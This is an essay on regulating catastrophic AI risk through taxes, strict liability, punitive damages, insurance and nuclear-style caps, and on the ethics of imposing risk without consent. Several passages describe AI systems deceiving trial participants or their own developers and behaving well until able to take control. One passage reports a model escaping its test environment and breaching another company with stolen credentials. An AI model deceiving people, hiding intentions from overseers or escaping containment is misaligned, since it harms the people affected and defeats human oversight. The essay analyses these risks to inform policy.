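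Measuring the danger is a harder problem for a tax. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, explains why he doesn't want a similar tax on AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can differ enormously in how dangerous they are. A tax on size would therefore charge careful and careless developers the same. If officials could measure a model's danger before its release, they could decide whether to allow the release instead of taxing it.

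Faivre and Cen cite two taxes that politicians have proposed. A bill from Senator Sanders would take a one-time tax in shares from large AI companies to start a public fund, and a Virginia proposal would tax the electricity that data centres use. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, and that the money could pay for oversight of AI. But a company couldn't reduce what it owes under either tax by making its next model safer.

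### When the damages exceed what a company owns

Tort law, which lets people sue for harm that isn't a breach of contract, avoids the measurement problem because nobody has to estimate the danger until something has gone wrong. The company, which knows its own systems best, decides what precautions to take.

American courts mostly apply a negligence rule, under which the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this with a road accident. If a driver runs someone over, the court will ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. A court would similarly ask whether an AI company ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have built the model at all.

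Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, even if they were careful. This rule already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, and Weil wants courts or legislatures to extend it to training and releasing frontier AI.

Strict liability works only if the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so he takes only as much care as he would to avoid a $30,000 bill. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Shavell's other example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

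Let x be what a company spends on safety, p(x) the resulting chance of a catastrophe, L the harm and A what the company owns. Society wants the company to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x)L

but the company, if A is smaller than L, minimises

x + p(x)A.

If the company has assets (A) of $1.6 trillion and the harm (L) is $8 quadrillion, the company takes into account about 0.02% of the harm, almost as little as it would if there were no liability law.

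Liability adds no deterrent against extinction, because shareholders would lose everything anyway and nobody would be left to sue. It does more to deter smaller disasters, but owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If damages are $10 million per death, 160,000 deaths would bankrupt a company worth $1.6 trillion, and its owners would lose the same amount if a million people died.

Shavell found that the negligence rule suffers less from this problem. Suppose the man with $30,000 could spend $2,000 to cut the chance of his accident from 10% to 5%. That would save $5,000 of expected harm, so he should do it. Under strict liability it saves him only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so he doesn't. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees him from liability altogether. That saves him 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so he pays for it.

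This is a drawback of Weil's preference for strict liability. He answers that a negligence rule requires courts to know what proper care is, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. A company could follow the best practice of the day and still cause a disaster. If following it also ended the company's liability, the company would have little financial reason to look for anything better.

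### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil would solve the judgment-proof problem by charging a company for the risk of a large disaster when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines a company using an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall seriously ill. They can sue for what they lost. But the company had released a system that would deceive people, and it was partly luck that this came to light in a drug trial rather than somewhere worse. Weil would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' own losses, to cover the greater harm the system might have caused.

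For a single type of accident, the sum is

punitive damages = (chance of the uncompensable disaster × its cost) ÷ chance of the compensable accident.

The expected harm is divided by the chance of the smaller accident because the company pays only if that accident happens. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, a loss valued at $8 quadrillion. The expected harm is then $8bn. If there is a 1% chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit, the award has to be $800bn for the company's expected payment to equal that harm.

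In an example from Weil's 2024 article, an AI system causes 100 people $100,000 of harm each, and the court finds that it also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil awards the victims $2bn in total, the expected harm from the catastrophe. But the company pays only if the accident happens, so $2bn is enough only if the accident was certain. If the accident had a 10% chance of happening, the award should be $20bn, which makes the company's expected payment $2bn.

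A company worth $800bn would lose everything to the award in the first example. The threat would work as intended, since the company should be willing to spend up to $8bn to remove the danger. But if the risk of catastrophe were two in a million, the right award would be $1.6 trillion and the company could still pay only $800bn, so doubling the risk would add nothing to its expected cost. In general, a company's expected payment can't exceed its value multiplied by the chance of the smaller accident. Even if that accident were certain, a company worth $1.6 trillion could pay for a risk of catastrophe of no more than one in 5,000.

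Estimates like Amodei's 10% to 25% are hundreds of times higher than that. They concern AI as a whole rather than one model, so they don't show that Weil's scheme would fail for a particular release. But if a single release carried a risk of even 1%, no damages award could come close to covering it.

The scheme would also need a change in the law. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them far exceed the victims' losses. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, concedes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change, and a legislature could announce the rule before the first accident.

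### Would it work?

One objection is that juries can't estimate a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Weil told Filan that their estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as the errors aren't biased in one direction, because what matters is how much a company expects to pay. He added that regulators also have to guess at the danger, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula to limit what juries could decide, but Weil thought the formula was arbitrary.

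Weil's reply is right for moderate awards but not for enormous ones, because juries' errors cancel out only if the company can afford the awards that are too high. Suppose the correct award is $800bn, and half of all juries award nothing while the other half award $1.6 trillion. The average award would be correct, but a company worth $800bn could pay only half of the larger one, so it would expect to pay $400bn.

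Weil worries more that small accidents, which he calls warning shots, may be rare. He says that if there are 1,000 for each uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. In 2024 he put the largest policies at around $10bn. At that limit, charging for the full $8 quadrillion would take 800,000 warning shots per extinction. With the $1 trillion limit he used in his paper, it would take 8,000.

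Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without preventing the large one. They could train a model not to deceive patients while leaving it willing to deceive its makers. Weil would therefore base the award on how much the precautions needed to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the chance of the large one. That is sensible, but it gives the court a second very uncertain number to estimate. The scheme also can't deal with a model that behaves perfectly until it is able to take control, because there would be no earlier accident to sue over. Weil accepts this, and says that if earlier accidents look unlikely, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do drugs.

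A company might move abroad to escape such a law. It would still be liable to people it hurt in countries that had the law, but those people might struggle to collect, so Weil would like treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. Other companies may not believe in the danger, so the threat of damages won't worry them. He proposes compulsory insurance for these companies, which would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to share their view.

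### What an insurer would have to cover

A judgment-proof company won't normally buy full insurance, since part of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell therefore considered making insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see how careful the company is and sets the premium accordingly, the company takes the right amount of care. If the insurer can't see this, compulsory insurance can make the company less careful. He describes an electricity company worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. The company might pay for extra inspections if its own $200 million were at stake, but skip them if the policy covered its losses.

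An AI insurer would have to judge whether a model was safe, and Anthropic has told investors that it may become less able to measure this itself. Weil hopes insurers would demand better tests. Under his plan, a regulator would decide how much cover a model needed, and the company could release the model only if an insurer would sell that cover at a price the company could afford.

A more basic difficulty is that the losses could be too large for any insurer to pay. A $10bn policy covers about 1,000 deaths at the value placed on a life in America. An insurer could charge an $8bn premium for a one-in-a-million chance of an $8 quadrillion loss, but it couldn't pay the claim, so it would be judgment-proof as well. It would also never have to pay for an extinction. It would therefore have a financial reason to prevent accidents costing perhaps $10bn or $100bn, but no more reason than anyone else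 to prevent extinction.

These sums are consistent with Anthropic's warning in its S-1, quoted by Nolan, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. Insurers seem reluctant to cover even lesser disasters. A commenter on Nottingham's post wrote that the largest insurers want nothing to do with this market, and quoted a warning about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A blog comment is weak evidence of what insurers will sell, but the worry it describes is standard. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so premiums from thousands of houses can pay for the few that burn. But if one AI model runs inside thousands of businesses, a single fault could produce claims from all of them on the same day.

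A bond would avoid relying on an insurer. The company would deposit money before releasing a model and get it back if no harm followed within a set time. Shavell discusses a similar rule, which requires a business to own a minimum amount before it may do something dangerous. He objects that the rule can exclude people who ought to be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, but be so unlikely to that the expected harm is $100,000. An owner who could easily pay $100,000 might not have the millions.

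For frontier AI, a bond would at least keep money available for victims' claims. A court could draw on the deposit to pay Weil's punitive damages after a warning shot. But no company can deposit more than it owns or can borrow, so a bond doesn't raise the ceiling of one in 5,000 by much. After an extinction, nobody would be left to forfeit or collect the bond.

### What nuclear power companies pay

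The United States has required insurance against a catastrophic risk since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of a nuclear power station in 2025 must buy $500 million of private cover for each site, and the premium for a site with one reactor averages about $1.1 million a year. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5% surcharge, the total cover is a little over $16bn.

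That is also the limit of what the industry owes. Congress would have to approve any payment above it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law doesn't say where the money would come from. Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so they would take more than six years to pay the full bill. Householders can't buy their own cover, because all American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

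No accident has yet led to claims large enough to reach the Act's shared layer of cover. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid out about $71 million, roughly half the private cover then available.

The industry pays for damage up to the cap, and each owner has a reason to care whether its competitors are careful. Above the cap, the public carries the risk without charging for it. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding Nuclear Subsidies* (2021) counts this as a subsidy and says there is no reliable estimate of how much damage an accident could do. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, also considered the cap a subsidy in 2008, but thought it a small one. The cap was then about $10bn, and the office estimated that insuring against all damage, rather than only damage up to the cap, would probably add less than 1% to the lifetime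 cost of electricity from a new plant.

The Price-Anderson subsidy is small because engineers think very large nuclear accidents are very unlikely, and because even a terrible one would affect only one region. Neither reason applies to an AI catastrophe. Under the same $16bn cap, the public would bear almost all of an $8 quadrillion loss, which is 500,000 times the cap.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a cap on liability does nothing to limit the harm itself, but argues that the promise of one might persuade AI companies to submit to federal certification and document their safety work. Weil rejects this model for AI. He thinks it suits nuclear power, where regulators know how to make a plant safe and insurance only has to compensate the victims. He thinks nobody can write such rules for frontier AI, so he wants developers to keep fearing the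 largest losses. His argument is stronger on incentives, but a judgment-proof company's liability is already limited in practice to what it can pay, whether or not Congress enacts a cap.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped from its test environment and got into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, that the resulting danger to the public and to critical infrastructure is a public nuisance, and that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit also includes a claim under the state's unfair competition law and seeks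 civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which relays reports by the Guardian and the BBC.

This is close to the kind of case Weil had in mind, in which limited damage reveals a much larger danger. A nuisance claim also lets the state act for the public, without waiting for a victim who has lost enough to sue. Bonta describes the break-in as one of "80 known incidents", a figure that The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports. The reports don't explain what the incidents were. But if many of them did real harm, warning shots are much less rare than Weil's critics feared, and each award could be smaller. An expected harm of $8 billion spread over 80 accidents comes to $100 million each, which OpenAI could pay.

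Bonta, however, wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, rather than pay damages of that sort. Taking away a wrongdoer's gain is called disgorgement. The amount depends on what OpenAI earned, so it would be the same whether the chance of a catastrophe was one in a million or one in a hundred. California could therefore win everything it has asked for without making OpenAI pay for the larger risk.

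OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If both are right, the whole industry has been running a risk it could foresee, and American courts don't always accept common practice as an excuse. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owners for not carrying a working radio, though most tugs had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. That was a negligence case, and Bonta's claims are different, but a judge may well consider how little it would have cost OpenAI to contain its test.

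### Does paying for a risk give a right to impose it?

Suppose the practical problems were solved, and a company paid in full for a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $1 million a life, it would owe $8bn, or a dollar for each person on Earth. If it paid each person that dollar, it would have internalised the cost and economists would have no further complaint about its incentives, but the people it paid might well still object.

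Defenders of the payment can point out that drivers endanger pedestrians every day without asking them, and we allow it as long as the drivers are insured and obey the rules. We also let factories emit pollution that kills a small number of people, and ask the factories to pay for it. If payment could never justify a risk, hardly any activity would be allowed.

But for some wrongs, nobody thinks a fee is enough. Faivre and Cen suggest that harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. An employer who refused to hire women and paid a tax on each refusal would still wrong them, even if the tax were set at the right level. A more accurate estimate of the harm won't settle whether exposing someone to a small chance of death is more like discrimination or more like driving, because that depends on what people owe one another.

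The $1 million figure is an average, so some people who would refuse the dollar get it anyway, along with the risk. The law restricts forced sales like this. A government can take a family's house to build a road if it pays what the house is worth, but a neighbour who wants a bigger garden can't, even if he offers twice as much. An AI company that paid people for the risk without asking them would be in the neighbour's position, unless a public authority with the right to decide had approved the exchange.

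## Is it wrong to impose the risk without consent?

Philosophers use "risk imposition" to mean exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. If imposing a risk without consent is wrong in itself, a company would have no right to create the danger even if it paid for all of it.

### Asking the passengers

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes. Almost anybody would say no, given a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

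Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5 when Häggström wrote the paper. Like the driver, Altman had to weigh a benefit against a chance of disaster. But nobody could reliably say how big that chance was, and eight billion lives were at stake instead of four. And unlike the driver, who had asked his passengers, Altman had asked few people or none. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty than the driver to hold back.

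The example is less fair to Altman than it looks, because the driver's offer is so bad. For a passenger with 40 years to live, a 1% chance of death shortens life by nearly five months on average, and the jump saves five minutes. The possible gains from AI are much larger. In Jones's models, even fairly cautious people would accept a risk of 2% to 5% for fast enough growth.

A closer comparison would have a man in the front seat who is having a heart attack and being driven to hospital. If five minutes made a large difference to his chance of survival, he would want the driver to jump the red lights, and he might be right. But the driver should still ask the passengers in the back, because they could die too, and a gamble that is good for the patient may not be good for them.

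The fact that nothing terrible followed the release of GPT-5 doesn't settle whether the release was acceptable. The same is true of the first atomic bomb test, which did not set fire to the atmosphere. A driver who jumps his car over a gap in the road against his passengers' wishes has wronged them even if the car lands safely.

### Risking your own life and risking someone else's

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), moral philosophers had not treated risk systematically until recently. They could leave it to decision theorists, who multiplied the value of each outcome by its probability and added up the results. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that this method does not distinguish between endangering yourself and endangering someone else for the same advantage. A climber who accepts a 1% chance of death to reach a summit is reckless at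 worst. If he sends a porter up in his place without mentioning the danger, he does something much worse, even if the porter survives.

Nearly everything we do puts somebody at risk, which makes it hard to claim that everyone has a right not to be put at risk. A person who lights a gas stove exposes the neighbours to a tiny chance of an explosion, and nobody thinks she needs their permission. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson worked on this problem in her essay *Imposing Risks* (1986). In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she accepted that people have a right not to be harmed but doubted that they have a further right not to be exposed to a risk of harm. Anyone who believes in the further right has to say how high the risk must be before the right applies.

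Thomson could still condemn a reckless gamble on other grounds. But if a company violates a right only when the harm occurs, that right is of little use against extinction, because nobody would be left to seek redress.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it no longer violates their rights. He found no good answer in the natural-rights tradition. Society could forbid risky acts, or allow them as long as whoever takes the risk compensates the victims. Nozick objected to relying on compensation because, if people could break your arm whenever they paid for it, you would live in fear even if nobody ever did it, and nobody would compensate you for the fear.

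His other worry was about who keeps the gain. Suppose releasing a model is worth $100bn to a company, which pays eight billion people a dollar each for the risk and keeps the remaining $92bn. In an ordinary sale, those people could have held out for some of that $92bn. A company that pays them only enough to make up for the risk takes away their chance to bargain as well as their chance to refuse. So the lack of consent can make the profit unfair even when the compensation fully covers the risk.

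Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky act sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. If neighbours forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, they should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with his taxi fares. But that duty covers only ordinary activities that people need for a normal life. Building frontier AI isn't one of them, so a company that had to stop could not use Nozick's principle to claim its lost profits.

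Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This exception allows everyday risks such as gas stoves and driving. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to travel, and traffic rules limit the danger.

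Frontier AI could meet the second half of Hansson's condition, since consumers usually receive most of the value of a new technology. The first half is harder to meet. Drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another, but most people pose no risk to Anthropic's staff comparable to the one Anthropic's work may pose to them, and they have no part in setting the rules that limit the danger. A defender can say that fairness doesn't require equal risks, as when a town accepts a chemical plant that makes medicines for everyone, but someone other than the plant's owner normally decides how safe the plant has to be.

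### Chances and outcomes

Contractualist philosophers ask whether people could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. They compare one person's complaint with another's and don't add complaints together, so a million people's mild annoyance can't outweigh one person's death. The comparison is harder when the harm is uncertain, because a person who faces a tiny chance of death seems to have a small complaint, but a very large one if she dies.

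In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick compares judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand with judging it by the outcomes. He imagines a disease that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Every child's prospects are arguably better with the second vaccine, although about 1,000 children will die. If only outcomes mattered, those children's complaints would rule it out, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick thinks the second vaccine is permissible, because one can justify it to each child in advance.

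In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the best-known statement of contractualism, T. M. Scanlon argued that a harm's low probability doesn't weaken the victim's complaint, though it does affect how much care others have to take. This view permits ordinary risks, because nobody can reasonably demand precautions that would make normal life impossible.

Under Frick's test, an AI company has to show that its work improves each person's prospects. Under Scanlon's, it has to show that it took all the care one could reasonably ask, which seems hard for any company in a hurry. In Gan's scenario, a modest loss of service to customers removed most of the risk of catastrophe. No customer's loss of service is comparable to a death, but a sick person's loss of a cure is. A company could therefore defend its speed by pointing to people who would die because of a delay, but not to customers who would lose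 service.

With the second vaccine in Frick's example, some children die so that the others can walk normally. Extinction is different, because if AI kills either everyone or no one, no group survives at the victims' expense. This helps the companies by weakening the complaint that some people were sacrificed for others, but the complaint that somebody else made the choice is as strong as before.

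### If everybody had a veto

A surgeon can't operate on a competent adult who refuses. Häggström considers whether the same rule could apply to AI, drawing on Hansson's argument about large engineering projects. Giving each affected person a veto would stop any project that affects many people. Without a veto, some people are exposed to the project without having consented, and Hansson thinks it is misleading to call this informed consent when they have no right to opt out.

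Requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block a project, or demand most of the profit for agreeing. If all but one in a million of the world's people agreed, 8,000 would still refuse. Häggström accepts that such vetoes would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer.

A veto would also favour people who can safely wait. Someone who is dying of a disease that AI might cure hasn't consented to a delay. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, so the lack of consent to the risk matters more than the lack of consent to the delay. But it would be odd to treat the first as decisive and ignore the second.

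So the companies need some substitute for everyone's consent, and people have suggested several.

The argument that customers consent to the risk by using the product is weak, because a person who cancels a ChatGPT subscription is in as much danger as before. Many people also haven't signed up. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all.

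Another substitute for consent is expected benefit. If the gamble is good for each person, perhaps each person would have accepted it. At a 10% risk of death for everyone, a patient with two years to live, to whom AI would give 20, can expect 18 years, a gain of 16. A healthy woman of 20 with 60 years ahead of her, who would gain only five more, can expect 90% of 65 years, or 58.5, so she loses a year and a half. She comes out ahead only if the risk is below about 7.7%.

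She also has the better option of waiting until the technology is safer. A reader of Häggström's blog sympathised with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of advanced AI to a risky but necessary operation, but added that one should generally postpone an operation until it is safe. The reader said he would accept a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for very long, good lives, and would seriously consider 20%. Häggström doubted that ordinary people would agree, and wrote that they should at least be "asked for permission before we set the world on fire".

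The best substitute for individual consent is a public decision. Democracies routinely expose minorities to risks they voted against, for instance when they build roads or go to war, and most people accept this if the vote was fair. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters are well informed about it, but he saw none in 2025. Even a perfect American election would leave out the people in other countries, who are about 96% of those at risk. A national vote could give a company much better authority than it has now, but only some form of international agreement could represent people elsewhere.

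### The Faust parameter

Any public decision would have to settle how much risk is acceptable. Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he might accept as much as a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this number his "Faust parameter", and some readers mistook it for his forecast. He also put the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He gave a similar or higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing with great caution.

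How much risk a person would accept depends on what they are offered. A theoretical computer scientist may want those answers more than most people do, and a parent with a sick child might accept more risk for a cure than for any amount of knowledge. His willingness to accept a 2% risk also gives nobody permission to impose it on his neighbours.

Häggström adds a warning about arithmetic. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. If every release carries a separate risk f, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is

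1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 2%, the total risk passes one-half at the 35th release, reaching about 51%. To keep the total risk for 35 releases to 2%, each release would have to carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

The 51% figure assumes that each release brings a separate danger. Suppose instead that the only danger is a 2% chance of a fatal flaw in the way everybody trains these models, and that the flaw would show up in the first release. A safe first release would then rule out the flaw, so later releases would add nothing to the 2% total. The real total is probably between these two figures, because a safe release is some evidence that the next one will be safe, but weaker evidence if the next model is much more capable.

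Even without the exact figure, it follows that a limit should apply to the total risk from all companies' releases rather than to each release separately. If five companies each took a single independent 2% risk, the total risk would be 9.6%, even though each company had stayed within a 2% limit. And if each company may choose its own Faust parameter, everybody is exposed to the risk accepted by the company most willing to take it.

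Häggström doesn't give a Faust parameter of his own. He considers a risk of 10⁻³⁰ too small to matter, and notes that a one-in-a-million risk would mean 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of relying on expected values when the probabilities are tiny. He puts the current risk in double-digit percentages. Others dispute that estimate, and he replies that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model.

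Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes someone who checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it is unloaded. If another person then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, because a higher stake calls for more certainty. Hansson also notes that for people who aren't experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may make up most of the risk. If a company calculates a one-in-a-million risk, but there is a 1% chance that its analysis is mistaken and the real risk is 1%, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the company's figure.

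### What the public will accept

Few surveys have asked people about specific probabilities of catastrophe. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes one such survey, of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and most would support a delay of 50 years, which for many of them would mean never seeing the benefits.

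The first result is a problem for the view that expected benefit can stand in for consent. For a person with 40 years left, the offer is worth more than 19 extra years on average, yet half the sample refused it. They may not have believed the promise, or they may have cared more about the end of humanity than about their own deaths. Whatever the reason, we can't assume that people would agree to a gamble because it is good for them.

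In the same survey, 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. The comparison is loose because AI has no equivalent of a flight. If the standard meant a one-in-30-million chance of killing everyone at each release, the expected toll would be about 270 deaths per release, roughly the number of people on a full airliner.

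The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, paid for the Bryson Gillette survey of September and October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence, which included supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' fears of extreme risks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should build it, either ever (30%) or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

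Ignorance doesn't explain these answers. Of the respondents who knew most about what AI can already do, 79% thought the possibility of extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. But 52% of the people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group that Bryson Gillette lists. They may understand the technology better, but they also earn their living from it.

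Several pollsters asked about the subject again in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. One was an online poll of Americans that Public First ran for Politico, reported by the Chinese-language service of the Russian state agency Sputnik in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). In that poll, 78% saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity. To make AI safer, 43% would accept America falling behind other countries, while 37% would take the risk to keep its lead.

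A fortnight later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down, and 9% would not. Support for a complete stop depends heavily on what else is on offer:

| Survey of Americans | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Whether to pause advanced AI at once until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
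| Sputnik, on the Politico poll, September 2026 | Whether to pause because AI is already advanced enough, or continue for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Which of four options on pace companies should follow | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Quinnipiac respondents could choose to slow AI development, and many who would otherwise have backed a pause probably did, so the table doesn't show that the public is growing calmer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

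People have firmer views about who should be in charge. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific bodies, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Australia, only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. But someone who wants a regulator to decide may be happy for a company to develop AI and profit from it.

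Survey results are neither consent nor a binding refusal. In the Politico poll, the 37% who would take the risk can't accept it for the 43% who wouldn't. But the surveys do rule out the claim that the public has quietly agreed to let the companies decide.

### Nobody voted for the motor car

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of professing respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. As a description, this is largely right. OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves, within legal limits, when a model is ready, and the law has not required a public vote on the risk of extinction.

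The best reply is that innovation has always imposed risks without consent, as electricity and the motor car did. The reader who argued with Häggström made the more general point that "most decisions in history were taken without consent or voting". If inventors had needed everyone's agreement, people today would be much poorer and would die younger. The reply can also be put in Hansson's terms, since we are all exposed to other people's inventions, we all benefit from them, and almost everybody comes out ahead over a lifetime.

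That is a good defence of innovation in general, but it relies on people being able to correct mistakes. Cars killed many people before governments required seat belts, and oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades before governments banned it. The public didn't consent beforehand, but it could see what had happened and then change the rules or withdraw the product. People who lose from one invention can also gain from the next. After extinction, nobody could correct the mistake or gain from a later invention, so any approval has to come first.

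The reply therefore justifies some AI work better than the rest. If the worst harm a model could plausibly do is serious but survivable, its maker can claim the same freedom as a car maker and accept the same liability and regulation afterwards. A company that may be building something it can't switch off needs permission in advance from a body entitled to speak for the people at risk. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade puts frontier AI as a whole in that category.

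## Does profit make it worse, or only the risk?

One objection to the whole case against profit is that profit makes no difference to whether imposing the risk is wrong. Suppose two drivers race through a village at 100 miles an hour, one to win a bet and the other for fun. Both put the villagers in equal danger, so it would be odd for the villagers to complain only about the bet. Similarly, a charity that exposed everybody to the same risk of extinction would be doing the same wrong as a company, and if the risk is acceptable, the company may earn money from it like anyone else.

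Häggström is a severe critic of the companies, but his argument fits this objection well, because it would still stand if they gave up all their profits. He condemns them because the risk is large, the public hasn't agreed to it and the safety tests don't work. He brings in market incentives only afterwards, as one of four explanations of why the companies carry on. The others are the belief that someone else would build the technology anyway, the wish to get there before a less trustworthy rival, and a macho confidence that they can handle it.

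A critic can deny two assumptions behind the objection. The first is that whether a risk is acceptable doesn't depend on who collects the gains. The second is that the company and the charity would create the same amount of danger.

### Who gains and who is in danger

Extinction would kill everybody, but few people own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the $83 offer price, those shares are worth an average of $20bn per founder.

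An average person outside the company gets no shares, but she does get cheaper and better services. If innovators keep only 2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, those services roughly offset a 1% risk of death for her, while the same gamble makes the founder a billionaire.

The two groups also get different amounts of information. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

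Fairness does give the critic an answer, because the same activity can be acceptable on some terms and unacceptable on others. A village might reasonably let a quarry blast nearby if the villagers get jobs and a new road, but refuse if they get nothing in return. Hansson's condition that risk-taking should be fair and work to everyone's advantage also implies that the terms matter.

But if the complaint is that the gains are badly shared, the remedy is to share them, since destroying Anthropic's profits would make the founders poorer without making anyone safer. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei himself has suggested redistributing wealth through progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits. Even complete sharing would do little for the people at risk, though. If everyone on Earth received an equal part of Anthropic's $1.6tn, each would get $200, enough to compensate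 for a risk of one in 5,000. Most of what outsiders stand to gain or lose comes from the technology itself, so anyone who thinks the risk is far too high will still think so after receiving a share.

### Keeping the proceeds of a wrong

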